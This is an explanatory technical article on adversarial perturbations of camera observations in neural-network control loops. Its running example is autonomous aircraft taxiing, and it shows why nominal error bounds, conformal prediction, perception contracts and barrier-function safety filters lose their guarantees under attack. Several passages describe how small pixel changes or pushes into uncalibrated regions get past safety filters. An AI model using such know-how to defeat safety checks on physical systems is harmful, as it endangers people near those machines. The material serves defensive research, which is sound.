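# Adversarial attacks on sensor observations in neural-network control loops, and why fixed error bounds fail

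## Control loops that rely on a neural network to see

Autonomous taxiing is a research problem in which a small aircraft has to steer itself along the centreline of a runway using only images from a camera on its wing. A neural network (a function whose internal numbers are set by training on example images) estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A short formula turns those two values into a steering angle. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this kind of system a neural feedback loop, and many drones, cars and mobile robots that steer by camera work the same way.

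Anyone who can change the picture can change the network's output, and therefore the steering. An adversarial attack on sensor observations is a deliberate change to the picture, often a slight one spread over many pixels, chosen to push the output in a harmful direction. Safety proofs for such machines often assume a limit on the network's error, and engineers often measure that limit with no attacker present. The taxiing aircraft is simple enough that we can work out by hand what a larger error does.

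Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, describe TaxiNet, an experimental aircraft taxiing system that Boeing developed for a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. Researchers at Stanford built a smaller version that other groups took up, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, still use taxiing as a case study. Boeing (2025) also reported tests of automatic taxiing on a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna that went up and down a runway at a NASA facility in California with its pilots largely hands off the controls. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes Boeing's experimental taxi system as based on machine learning. The numbers that follow all come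 from the smaller research version, which runs in a flight simulator.

### The aircraft, its camera and its controller

The simulated aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at a constant 5 metres per second. Its *state*, x, is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment. The steering formula uses two of them. The crosstrack position p is the distance in metres from the centreline, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction. The state also includes the distance travelled down the runway, which the formula does not use.

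The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the *control input* u, which for this aircraft is the steering angle. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, advance time in steps of a tenth of a second:

next p = p + 0.1 × 5 × sin θ

next θ = θ + 0.1 × (5/5) × tan u

The first 5 in each line is the speed, and the 5 under the fraction is the distance in metres between the front and back wheels. The second line gives the heading in radians. Rober and colleagues add a small disturbance to each line to cover outside forces and errors in the model. Steering turns the aircraft's nose, and the aircraft then moves in the direction the nose points, so a steering mistake takes time to change its sideways position.

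The *observation*, y, is what the sensors deliver at a given moment, which here is a single small image. The wing camera produces a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to grey and divided it into 128 square blocks. They kept one number per block, the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which favours the runway's painted markings. They then shifted all the values so that the average brightness was always the same, which helps when the light changes. The result is a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. A small image allows a small network, which Julian and colleagues expected might be less sensitive to altered pixels. A small network is also quicker for verification software to analyse.

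The image has 128 numbers, but the steering needs only two. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is therefore easy to write down the range of positions and headings in which an aircraft should be safe, but much harder to write down which grids of 128 grey values look like a runway. There is also no formula for the picture a real camera will take from a given position, in given light, on a runway with its own skid marks. One way around both difficulties is to leave images out of the analysis and assume only that the network's estimate is close to the truth.

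That answer is the *state estimate*, written x̂ ("x-hat"). It consists of an estimated position p̂ and an estimated heading error θ̂. The network that produces it has just 32 internal units. The *estimation error* is the difference x̂ − x, which a perfect network would keep at zero.

The *controller* is the formula that turns the estimate into a control input. With all angles in degrees, it is

u = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

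and the steering angle cannot exceed 12 degrees either way. Control engineers call this a proportional controller, because the correction grows in proportion to the deviation: 0.74 degrees of steering for each metre off the centreline, and 0.44 degrees for each degree of heading error. Both quantities in the formula carry hats. The true position appears nowhere in it.

The *safe set* contains the states the aircraft is allowed to be in. Rober and colleagues set the limit at the runway's edges, so a state is safe when p is between −10 and 10 metres. Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet was much stricter, a maximum of 1.5 metres from the centreline.

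The small network does well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud, starting the aircraft up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off its heading. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never much more than a metre.

### Estimating the state, or going straight to the steering

In the loop described so far, the network estimates the state and a separate formula computes the control input from that estimate. The alternative is an *end-to-end policy*, a network that maps the observation directly to the control input. Such a network takes an image and outputs a steering angle without first estimating position.

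The two designs can be closer than they sound. The last layer of the taxiing network only computes weighted sums, and so does a proportional controller, so Julian and colleagues folded the controller into that layer. The merged network maps the 8 by 16 image straight to a rudder command and steers exactly as the separate parts did, but it no longer outputs p̂ and θ̂. When those estimates are available, software can compare them with a second sensor, or with where the aircraft should be given where it was a moment ago, and engineers can prove a bound on their error. Without them, there is only a steering angle and no estimation error to bound. One could recover the estimates for the taxiing aircraft by undoing the merger, but a network trained from the start to steer need not contain anything that corresponds to p̂.

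In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) treat everything from image to control input as a single policy, so their method covers both designs. This works for finding failures in simulation, but most methods that work explicitly with error bounds need the estimate, so the separate design gets more attention below.

### How a wrong estimate moves the aircraft

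Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres from the centreline and its nose points 2 degrees away from it. If the estimate is correct, the controller gives u = −0.74 × 6 − 0.44 × 2, or about −5.3 degrees. The minus sign means a turn back towards the centreline. At this speed the nose turns at just over 5 degrees per second, so it points inward within half a second.

Now suppose the network returns zero for both values, as though the aircraft were on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The controller gives u = 0, so the wheels stay straight, the nose still points 2 degrees outward, and the aircraft moves 1.7 centimetres further out in the next tenth of a second. The wrong estimate has caused a wrong input, which has made the state worse, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. Nothing else in the loop corrects for the wrong estimate. If it stays at zero and there are no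 disturbances, the aircraft crosses the edge of the runway after about 23 seconds. By then the error in the position estimate has grown from 6 metres to 10.

Not every error of 6 metres does this. If p̂ is wrong but θ̂ is correct, the heading term still straightens the aircraft, which ends up rolling parallel to the centreline about 6.4 metres out, still on the runway. If p̂ is on the opposite side of the centreline from the aircraft, for example at −6 metres, the controller turns the aircraft outward and it leaves the runway much sooner. The harm an error does depends on its direction and on which part of the estimate it affects, as well as on its size.

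The danger of a perception error also depends on where the machine is. Chakraborty and Bansal point out that a fast drone's misjudgement is far more dangerous beside a wall than in an empty hallway. Their taxiing aircraft had the least room for error when it was near the edge of the runway and facing away from the centre, and the network made unusually large errors there because less of the runway was in view.

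How the aircraft fails also depends on the controller's two gains, the numbers by which it multiplies p̂ and θ̂. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) computed the most damaging errors within a set limit for several choices of these gains. With a large gain on heading, the aircraft drifted off course while the estimates showed it lined up with the centreline. With a large gain on position, the aircraft over-corrected for an offset it did not have and ran past the runway limit.

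Fremont and colleagues provide good evidence that the estimate is the weak point, even though their tests involved no attacker. They first tested a network supplied by Boeing, then trained their own version of TaxiNet with Boeing's training parameters and got qualitatively the same results. Their published figures come from more than 4,000 runs of the second version, between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., in clear weather, cloud and rain, starting up to 8 metres from the centreline. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. The causes they found were ordinary conditions, such as dim morning light, a crossing runway that hid the markings, and the aircraft's own shadow in the afternoon. When they repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates,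 every run met the requirement, so the steering was not at fault. These tests were much harder than those of Julian and colleagues and used a different network, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

Retraining helped a lot, and the best of the new networks left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, although it still went wrong at the crossing. But this kind of retraining deals with errors that arise on their own, in conditions a tester can think of and simulate, while an attacker looks for the errors that remain.

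### The safety filter needs the estimate too

A natural precaution is to check each command before it takes effect. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a *safety filter* as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when they could lead to a catastrophic failure. On the taxiing aircraft, a filter would let a steering command through unless it could take the aircraft past the 10-metre limit, in which case the filter would replace it with a hard turn inward.

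To do that, the filter needs the aircraft's position. If it uses the same x̂ as the controller, then in the example above it receives the position and heading of an aircraft on the centreline, for which u = 0 is a good command, and it lets the command through. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly lists fresh state estimates "with justified uncertainty bounds" among a filter's requirements. If a designer has tested the network thoroughly and never seen p̂ wrong by more than 1 metre, the filter can treat the aircraft as 1 metre nearer the edge than estimated and intervene earlier. This works as long as the error stays within 1 metre, but it doesn't help when the estimate is 6 metres out.

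Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the taxiing aircraft on the runway from most starting positions when the images are ordinary. Rober and colleagues made the aircraft leave the runway by slightly changing the pixels, then added a filter that prevented this. These results raise the questions of how large the estimation error can become when an attacker alters the observations, and whether a safety proof that assumed a smaller error still holds.

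## Where bounds on estimation error come from

Someone has to supply the error limit that a safety proof assumes. Rober and colleagues assume a limit on the error in each component of the state, such as metres for position and degrees for heading. They write that engineers can determine and verify these limits in a calibration stage after training. Such a limit is a *nominal error bound*, which describes the network's error under ordinary noise, without an attacker.

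A statement such as "the position error is at most 1 metre" can mean different things. A *worst-case limit* holds for every value of the noise in a stated set. A *probabilistic limit* holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, provided that the situations the machine meets come from a stated distribution (a rule for how often each situation occurs). An *observed limit* means only that nobody saw a larger error in some collection of data. People write all three as the same inequality, |p̂ − p| ≤ 1, so a reader who sees it in a proof often can't tell which one the author meant.

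### The largest error on a test set

The most direct method is to collect images taken from known positions, run the network on them and record the largest error. This observed limit applies to the next image only if that image comes from the same source as the test images. If it does, and an engineer has tested 999 independent images, each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to produce the largest error, so the new one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the old maximum. The taxiing aircraft takes ten pictures a second, or 1,000 in 100 seconds.

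A maximum is also hard to estimate, since one more image can raise it by any amount. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) warn in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* that the bootstrap, a common way to judge an estimate by resampling the same data, typically fails for maxima. They add that a common measure of rare, large losses requires billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

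A high quantile, such as the error that 99% of test images stay below, is steadier, but it ignores the worst 1%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many samples such a claim needs. If a fraction f of n samples stays within a limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true fraction is at least

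f − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Coming within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a limit fixed before the samples are drawn. Li and colleagues fit their limits to the same samples, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic.

An average error is even less useful. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, construct a machine that moves along a line and drifts away from zero unless its controller corrects it. The network's estimate is right everywhere in an interval except at a single position, where it returns zero. Random testing would almost certainly miss that position. They then choose a series of target positions, all inside the interval, that takes the machine to that position. Without the correction it needs there, the machine reaches the edge of the interval. Beyond the edge the network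 again returns zero, and the machine never comes back. The choice of targets causes this failure without anyone altering an image.

### A limit on how fast the error grows

A moving machine is nearly always somewhere between the positions that engineers tested. Dean and colleagues fill the gaps with an assumption about smoothness. They take a state x_d from the training data and assume that, within a radius r of it, the error changes by at most S metres for every metre of distance from x_d. The lemma follows at once:

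error at x ≤ error at x_d + S × (distance from x to x_d)

In this example with invented numbers, only the taxiing aircraft's position varies. The training data include an image from 4 metres off the centreline, where the network's position error is 0.3 metres. Let S be 0.2 and r be 2 metres. At 5.5 metres off the centreline, the error is at most 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6 metres. At 6.5 metres, the aircraft is outside the radius, and the lemma gives no limit unless another training point is within 2 metres. The lemma guarantees an error below 0.5 metres only if the aircraft stays within 1 metre of this training point or close enough to another one.

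Nobody knows S beforehand. Dean and colleagues estimate it by sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest slope they find, Ŝ. The error might rise more steeply between samples, so they add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ × (1 + g/τ) + L × g/τ

Here g is the greatest distance from any state in the neighbourhood to the nearest sample, L is an upper limit on the slope between any two states there, and the steepest slope must occur farther than τ from the training point. With Ŝ = 0.15, g = 0.05 metres, τ = 0.5 metres and L = 0.35, the result is the 0.2 used above. The method needs about (r/g)^d samples around each training point, where d is the number of quantities that vary, so it needs 40 samples for position alone and 1,600 for two quantities sampled equally finely. It also needs values for L and τ, which are further assumptions. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via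 Learned Perception Modules* (2022) contains a similar bound, which increases the training errors by an amount that depends on a smoothness constant and the density of the data.

If S is correct, the lemma bounds the worst-case error over every state in the neighbourhood. The lemma also assumes that a given state always produces the same image, which rules out changes in lighting. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to image noise if the noise has a bounded effect on the network's output.

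The lemma holds only near the training data, and the controller has to keep the machine there while acting on slightly wrong estimates. For linear dynamics, which taxiing resembles at small angles, Dean and colleagues prove when this works. Suppose that with perfect estimates the machine would stay within 0.5 metres of the training data, and that each metre of error can push it at most 2 metres further away. If no training error exceeds 0.3 metres, the error e and the distance d limit each other:

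e ≤ 0.3 + 0.2 d and d ≤ 0.5 + 2 e

Together these give e ≤ 0.67 metres and d ≤ 1.83 metres, so d stays within the 2-metre radius, as the argument requires. In a driving simulator, controllers designed with this condition kept the car near the training data. Standard controllers designed without it drove the car away from the data, and the position estimates then failed.

Dean and Recht later replaced the sampled slope with a proof that covers a whole region. If the training data sample the region densely and evenly, then with high probability the estimation error stays below a stated limit for every image from that region. With two measured quantities, halving their limit on the loss in route-tracking performance takes 64 times as much data.

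### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses the errors from past runs to calculate a probabilistic bound on the error in the next one. It requires no assumptions about smoothness or how the errors are distributed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autonomous systems that rely on neural networks for perception.

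An engineer first runs the machine N times in normal operation while another instrument records the true state. The largest estimation error in each of these calibration runs is that run's *score*. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability of failure, α, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The bound is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest score. If it equals 0.8 metres, the error has at least a 95% probability of staying within 0.8 metres throughout the next run.

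If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score doesn't exceed the bound in the lowest 95 places, so the bound holds with at least 95% probability. By the same reasoning, a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 old runs. With fewer, the method returns an infinite bound.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new run is called *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the order of the scores would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Independent runs from one distribution satisfy it, but successive images within a run do not, because each position follows from the last, so each whole run gets one score. An engineer could instead compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the chances of failure. But a 95% guarantee over 90 steps would then require about 99.94% at every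 step, which makes the bounds very loose.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set gives a bound that is slightly too small. When Geng and colleagues tested several conformal bounds with a 95% target, between 94.2% and 97.7% of new runs stayed within each bound.

A single error bound for the whole state space has to be wide enough to cover the places where the network is least accurate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) instead divides the state space into regions, using a search algorithm to choose the boundaries. It calibrates a separate bound for each region from each run's largest error there. The permitted failure probability, α, is divided among the regions. With five regions and α = 5%, each gets 1%, so the probability of a violation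 anywhere is at most 5%.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures, and software used the error bounds to compute the *reachable sets*, the states the car could be in at each of 90 steps. Loose error bounds enlarge these sets until they include unsafe states, even if the real car would never reach them. With seven regions, the largest set measured 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier conformal method whose bound varied with time. Geng and colleagues later tuned the earlier method and reduced its figure to 0.177, so part of the original advantage came from poor tuning of that method. The seven-region computation also took 256 hours, compared with 48. On a small racing car with a laser scanner, the total area of the reachable sets hardly changed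 (2.456 square metres compared with 2.469), but the guaranteed clearance from the wall rose from 20 centimetres to about 21.

The Mountain Car network's training data contained no blurred images, but the bounds still held because the calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs. Conformal prediction requires the calibration data, but not the training data, to resemble what the system will encounter in use.

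### Perception contracts

One can also start from the errors the controller can tolerate and then check whether the network stays within them. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot. For each true state, they computed a set of acceptable estimates, using data from the network to choose its centre and making it as large as they could while keeping the vehicle safe. They measured how often the network's estimates fell inside these sets. In some conditions more than 90% did, but the match was poor in parts of the state space.

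This idea became the *perception contract*, which Li and colleagues define as a function M that maps each true state x to a set M(x) of permitted estimates. The contract must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the network's estimate lies in M(x) for every state and environmental condition, such as lighting, in a stated range. *Correctness* means that the machine meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives. A contract for the taxiing aircraft might permit an error of 2 metres near the centreline but only half a metre near the edge.

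Software can prove worst-case correctness from the dynamics. A proof of conformance would also cover the worst case, but for large vision systems researchers check conformance on samples instead. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) explains that the network and its dependence on the environment are too complex for anything else. The safety claim therefore combines a proof with an error bound that is observed on samples or, at best, probabilistic.

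Li and colleagues built a contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. Their program repeatedly discarded lighting conditions until it could prove the landing safe in the rest. It discarded some conditions with ordinary daylight because glare from a low sun hid the runway's features. In the remaining conditions, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates satisfied the contract. On 30 simulated approaches, 98.6% did, leaving roughly 14 estimates per approach that did not. All 30 approaches met the safety requirement, though one left the set of states the proof allowed for. In the discarded conditions, 8 out of 10 approaches failed. The contract clearly helped show where the system works, but the proof did not strictly apply to the flights that succeeded.

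A perception contract bounds the estimate for a given true state, but a machine in operation doesn't know its true state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) instead learned to map each estimate to a set that contains the true state with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, and one without them failed to. Miao and colleagues applied a similar method to simulated cars following other cars in varied weather. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the method prevented the violation in 33. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not always contain the true state.

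### What happens when someone chooses the images

The experiments above involved only ordinary variation, such as blur, glare and rain. An attacker violates the first assumption of the conformal guarantee, that the scores are exchangeable. In the earlier example with 99 calibration runs, the 0.8-metre bound holds with 95% probability because the new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If an attacker can always push the error above 0.8 metres, the new run always lands in the top five places, and the probability that the bound holds falls to zero. More calibration runs of the same kind would only make the bound more precise for conditions without an attack.

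Including attacked runs in the calibration data gives a valid bound for an attacker who keeps using the same method with the same frequency. An attacker who knows about the calibration can switch to another method, so the bound has to cover everything the attacker could do within some limit. Some newer techniques enlarge conformal bounds to provide this coverage.

The slope lemma fails because an attacker who can alter the image can produce many different errors at the same position, even at a training point. Dean and colleagues do consider adversarial noise, but it acts on the machine's motion, and the image remains a fixed function of the state. If an attacker can add an amount A to the error in the earlier example, the first inequality becomes e ≤ 0.3 + 0.2 d + A, and the bound on the distance from the training data reaches the 2-metre radius when A is only 0.05 metres. For larger A, the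 proof no longer shows that the machine is safe, although it may be.

An attack also changes where the aircraft goes. Calibration runs with ordinary images mostly show the aircraft near the centreline, because a working controller keeps it there. An attacker who steers it 9 metres out moves it to where there are few or no calibration images. Chakraborty and Bansal found unusually large errors near the edge even without an attack, so the error may stay large after the attacker stops.

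The state-dependent bounds are weak where calibration data is missing. Geng and colleagues need a bound for every region, including those that no calibration run entered, so they merge each empty region with the neighbour that has the lowest bound. This is harmless in normal operation, because runs like the calibration runs rarely enter those regions. But an attack can push the machine into one, where the bound is among the lowest even though no errors have been measured there.

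Even without an attacker, the states a system visits can differ from those in the data, and researchers in this field treat this as an open problem. Dean and colleagues point out that a new controller visits different states from the one that collected the data. Waite and colleagues calibrate with the same controller that they verify, and leave other controllers to future work. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study aircraft taxiing with a shield that allows an action only if it is safe for every state in a conformal set. They write that the safety guarantee they want would be straightforward if the calibration data had the same distribution as the observations and states that the shielded aircraft meets. But restricting the aircraft's actions changes which states it meets. Li and colleagues limit their contracts to deployments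 where the sampling distribution stays the same.

An observed limit offers the least protection, because it covers only the images in the data. In the attack that drove Rober and colleagues' taxiing aircraft off the runway, no grey value changed by more than 0.021. A test set of ordinary images, however large, would be very unlikely to contain those combinations of small changes.

A worst-case limit still holds under attack if the set of images it covers includes every image the attacker could produce. For the taxiing aircraft, that set must include every way of changing the image's 128 numbers by up to 0.021 each, at every position the aircraft might reach. None of the bounds in this section covers such a set. Rober and colleagues observe that errors under attack are typically larger than those from random noise or imperfect training, so a nominal bound is likely to be too small as well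 as unproven.

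## What safety guarantees assume about estimation error

Engineers prove that the machine stays safe if certain conditions hold, including that the estimation error stays within its nominal bound. If an attack pushes the error past that bound, the proof is still valid, but engineers can't use it to predict what the machine will do.

### The argument in four premises

The details differ from one method to another, but most of these proofs rest on the same four premises:

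1. The machine starts in the safe set.
2. The model of the dynamics is right, including its limits on outside disturbances.
3. The estimation error is at most e at every step.
4. At every step there is a *permitted input*, one that takes every safe state within e of the estimate to another safe state, and the machine uses it.

Under these assumptions, the state never leaves the safe set. The true state lies within e of the estimate, so if it is safe now, the model predicts that the permitted input will take it to another safe state. Because the model is accurate, the next state is safe. The machine starts in a safe state, so the same argument applies at every step.

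An attack on the observations can push the estimation error beyond the assumed bound while the guarantee's other premises all remain true. The taxiing aircraft still starts on the runway and steers as modelled, and the filter still finds an input that is safe for every state near the estimate. But the true state is no longer near the estimate, so the input is not guaranteed to be safe for it.

An estimation error larger than e makes a safety violation possible, but not certain. In the landings that Li and colleagues simulated, some estimates broke the perception contract without causing a failure. The guarantee can also apply again if the attack ends while the machine is still in the safe set and the error returns to within e, since all four premises can hold from then on.

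### A wall and a corridor

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, and a filter stops it instantly when the estimated distance falls to 0.5 metres. The nominal error bound is also e = 0.5 metres. If the bound holds, the true distance when the robot stops is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so at worst the robot touches the wall.

If an attacker makes the estimate 2 metres too large, it reaches 0.5 metres only when the true distance is −1.5 metres, so the filter lets the robot go 1.5 metres past the wall. A real robot would hit the wall while the estimate was still 2 metres. If the attacker makes the estimate 2 metres too small instead, the robot stops 2.5 metres from the wall, which is safe but may prevent it from completing its task. If the estimate is 2 metres too large only while the robot is between 5 and 10 metres away, the attack has no effect, because the filter would not have stopped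 the robot there anyway.

Setting e to 2 metres prevents the robot from hitting the wall, as long as the attacker can't cause a larger error. But the robot then stops 2 metres short of every wall, even when its estimate is perfect. Someone who doesn't know what an attacker can do might choose a much larger e to be safe.

This fails because the region where the filter can guarantee safety shrinks as the error bound e grows. If the safe positions run from −10 to 10 metres, as on the runway, the filter must keep the estimate between −(10 − e) and 10 − e to guarantee from the current estimate alone that the machine is inside. That leaves a strip 19 metres wide if e is 0.5, 16 metres if e is 2, and only 2 metres if e is 9. If e is 10, no strip is left. Even an estimate of exactly zero is then compatible with a machine at either edge, and steering away from one edge could take it over the other.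 A bound large enough to cover any conceivable attack therefore satisfies the assumption about the error but leaves no input that the filter can permit.

Milder forms of this problem arise well before the strip disappears. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) starts from the premise that filters which allow for estimation error can leave a robot stuck in a narrow passage even when a safe path exists.

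### Control barrier functions

The wall filter lets the robot drive at any speed until it has to stop, but no real machine can stop instantly. A *control barrier function* makes the machine slow down as it approaches the edge of the safe set. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the wall, h can be the distance d.

The filter limits how fast h may decrease:

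rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number. If h decreased as fast as this allows, it would shrink like e^(−αt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and t is time. Such a quantity gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it, so a machine that starts inside the safe set stays inside. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at 4 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, and at half a metre per second when it is half a metre away.

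To use the condition, the filter needs to know how the control input u affects h. For a large class of machines the dynamics have the form

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x) u

where f describes how the state changes with no input and g describes the effect of the input. The chain rule then splits the rate of change of h into two parts. The part written L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change with no input, and L_g h(x) is the amount that each unit of input adds to it. The barrier condition becomes

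L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α h(x) ≥ 0

The filter replaces the controller's proposed input with the nearest one that satisfies this inequality. The calculation is quick because the inequality is linear in u. The theorem behind the filter requires a continuous controller that satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set. It also requires the true state x, since x appears in every term of the inequality.

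### A margin for the error

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) works out how much to tighten the condition when the filter has only the estimate x̂. Let c(x, u) be the left side of the inequality. The filter can calculate c(x̂, u), but safety depends on c(x, u), so the amount of tightening depends on how far apart the two can be.

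Suppose the error is at most ε. A *Lipschitz constant* is a limit on a function's slope, like S in the previous section. Let K_f, K_g and K_α be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and αh. Moving from x̂ to x changes L_f h by at most K_f ε, αh by at most K_α ε, and L_g h times u by at most K_g ε |u|. So c(x, u) can be smaller than c(x̂, u) by at most the sum of these, and the true condition holds whenever

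L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u + α h(x̂) ≥ ε (K_f + K_α) + ε K_g |u|

A function h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* if there is always an input that satisfies this inequality with > in place of ≥. The right side is the sum of two margins. The first, ε (K_f + K_α), is constant. The second, ε K_g |u|, grows with the size of the input, because a strong input is riskier when its effect depends on a state that is not known exactly.

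For the robot at the wall, u is its speed towards the wall, so L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1 everywhere. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero, which leaves only the margin αε, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α (d̂ − ε)

With ε = 0.5 metres, the permitted speed falls to zero at an estimated distance of half a metre, as in the simple filter above. If an attacker makes the estimate 2 metres too large, the permitted speed is α (d + 1.5). With α equal to 1 per second, the robot can hit the wall at 1.5 metres per second.

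The other margin matters if the robot drives at an angle to the wall. It then approaches the wall at its speed times the sine of that angle. If the estimated angle is wrong by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the estimated rate of approach is wrong by up to 0.1 times the speed, so a slow robot can tolerate the same angle error better than a fast one.

For some errors no input satisfies the tightened condition. Dean and colleagues show that one always exists if, at every safe state, the error limit is smaller than the larger of

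|L_g h| / (2 K_g) and (L_f h + α h) / (2 (K_f + K_α))

If the limit is below the left-hand quantity, the input affects h strongly enough that the error can't reverse the direction of the effect. If the limit is below the right-hand quantity, the machine satisfies the condition without any input. The limit varies from state to state, and the paper suggests collecting more training images in states where it is small.

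The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When the measured pitch angle was shifted by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, designed for errors up to ε = 0.2, kept it inside. In a second test, the measurement was replaced with estimates from a model trained on 800 camera images. The ordinary filter failed again, in a run where the error never exceeded 0.183. The robust filter kept the Segway safe in a run where the error reached 0.201, slightly above the bound its guarantee assumes. Each of these camera results comes from a single run.

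The proof uses only the size of the estimation error, so if ε bounded the error under attack, the guarantee would hold under attack too. In the Segway experiment, as in most others, ε bounded the error without an attack.

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) point out that even without an attacker, the true error can far exceed a fixed bound when the network receives observations unlike its training data. They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from the laser scans of a simulated racing car. An ordinary barrier filter, which has no margin for error, avoided every collision with such obstacles. But when the obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars, the car collided in 18% of 1,000 runs. For a simulated four-legged robot with a camera, collisions rose from 2% to 97% of runs when the researchers changed the obstacle from a sphere to a cube and made the scene look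 foggy.

Their own filter multiplies the margin by a score for how unfamiliar the observation is. It prevented all collisions in both experiments, but the outcome depended heavily on how they calculated the score. With one method, the car reached its goal in 96.1% of runs, while with another, which produced larger margins, it got stuck in 66.3%. In the successful version, the margin covered the true error in distance only about a fifth of the time, so the theorem's premise about the error was usually false and the theorem does not explain why the car avoided the obstacles. An attacker can also get around this filter by finding altered observations that produce a large error and a low score.

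### Guarantees for a larger set

A measurement-robust filter has to know ε in advance. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a *robust control barrier function* that engineers can build without knowing it. A wrong estimate leads to a wrong input, so they first work out what happens when the input is wrong by some amount. One version of their condition is

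L_f h + L_g h u + α h ≥ γ₁ |L_g h| + γ₂ |L_g h|²

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. Suppose the controller satisfies this at every state, but because of the estimation error the machine receives an input that is wrong by up to δ. The wrong input changes the rate of h by at most δ |L_g h|. At the true state, the left side is therefore still at least

(γ₁ − δ) |L_g h| + γ₂ |L_g h|²

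If δ is no larger than γ₁, this expression is never negative, so the ordinary barrier condition holds and the machine stays in the original safe set. If δ is larger, the expression can be negative, but never below −(δ − γ₁)² / 4γ₂. The machine may then leave the original safe set, but h never falls below that bound divided by α. The guarantee therefore covers only an enlarged set, which grows with the error. Kolathaya and Ames had given a guarantee of this kind for disturbances to the input in *Input-to-State Safety with Control Barrier Functions*.

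For the wall, take α = 1 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5. The filter now stops the robot at an estimated distance of 1 metre. If the estimate is 2 metres too large, the robot's speed is wrong by 2 metres per second, so δ = 2. The enlarged set then extends 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres behind the wall's surface. The robot would stop 1 metre behind the surface if the wall were not there.

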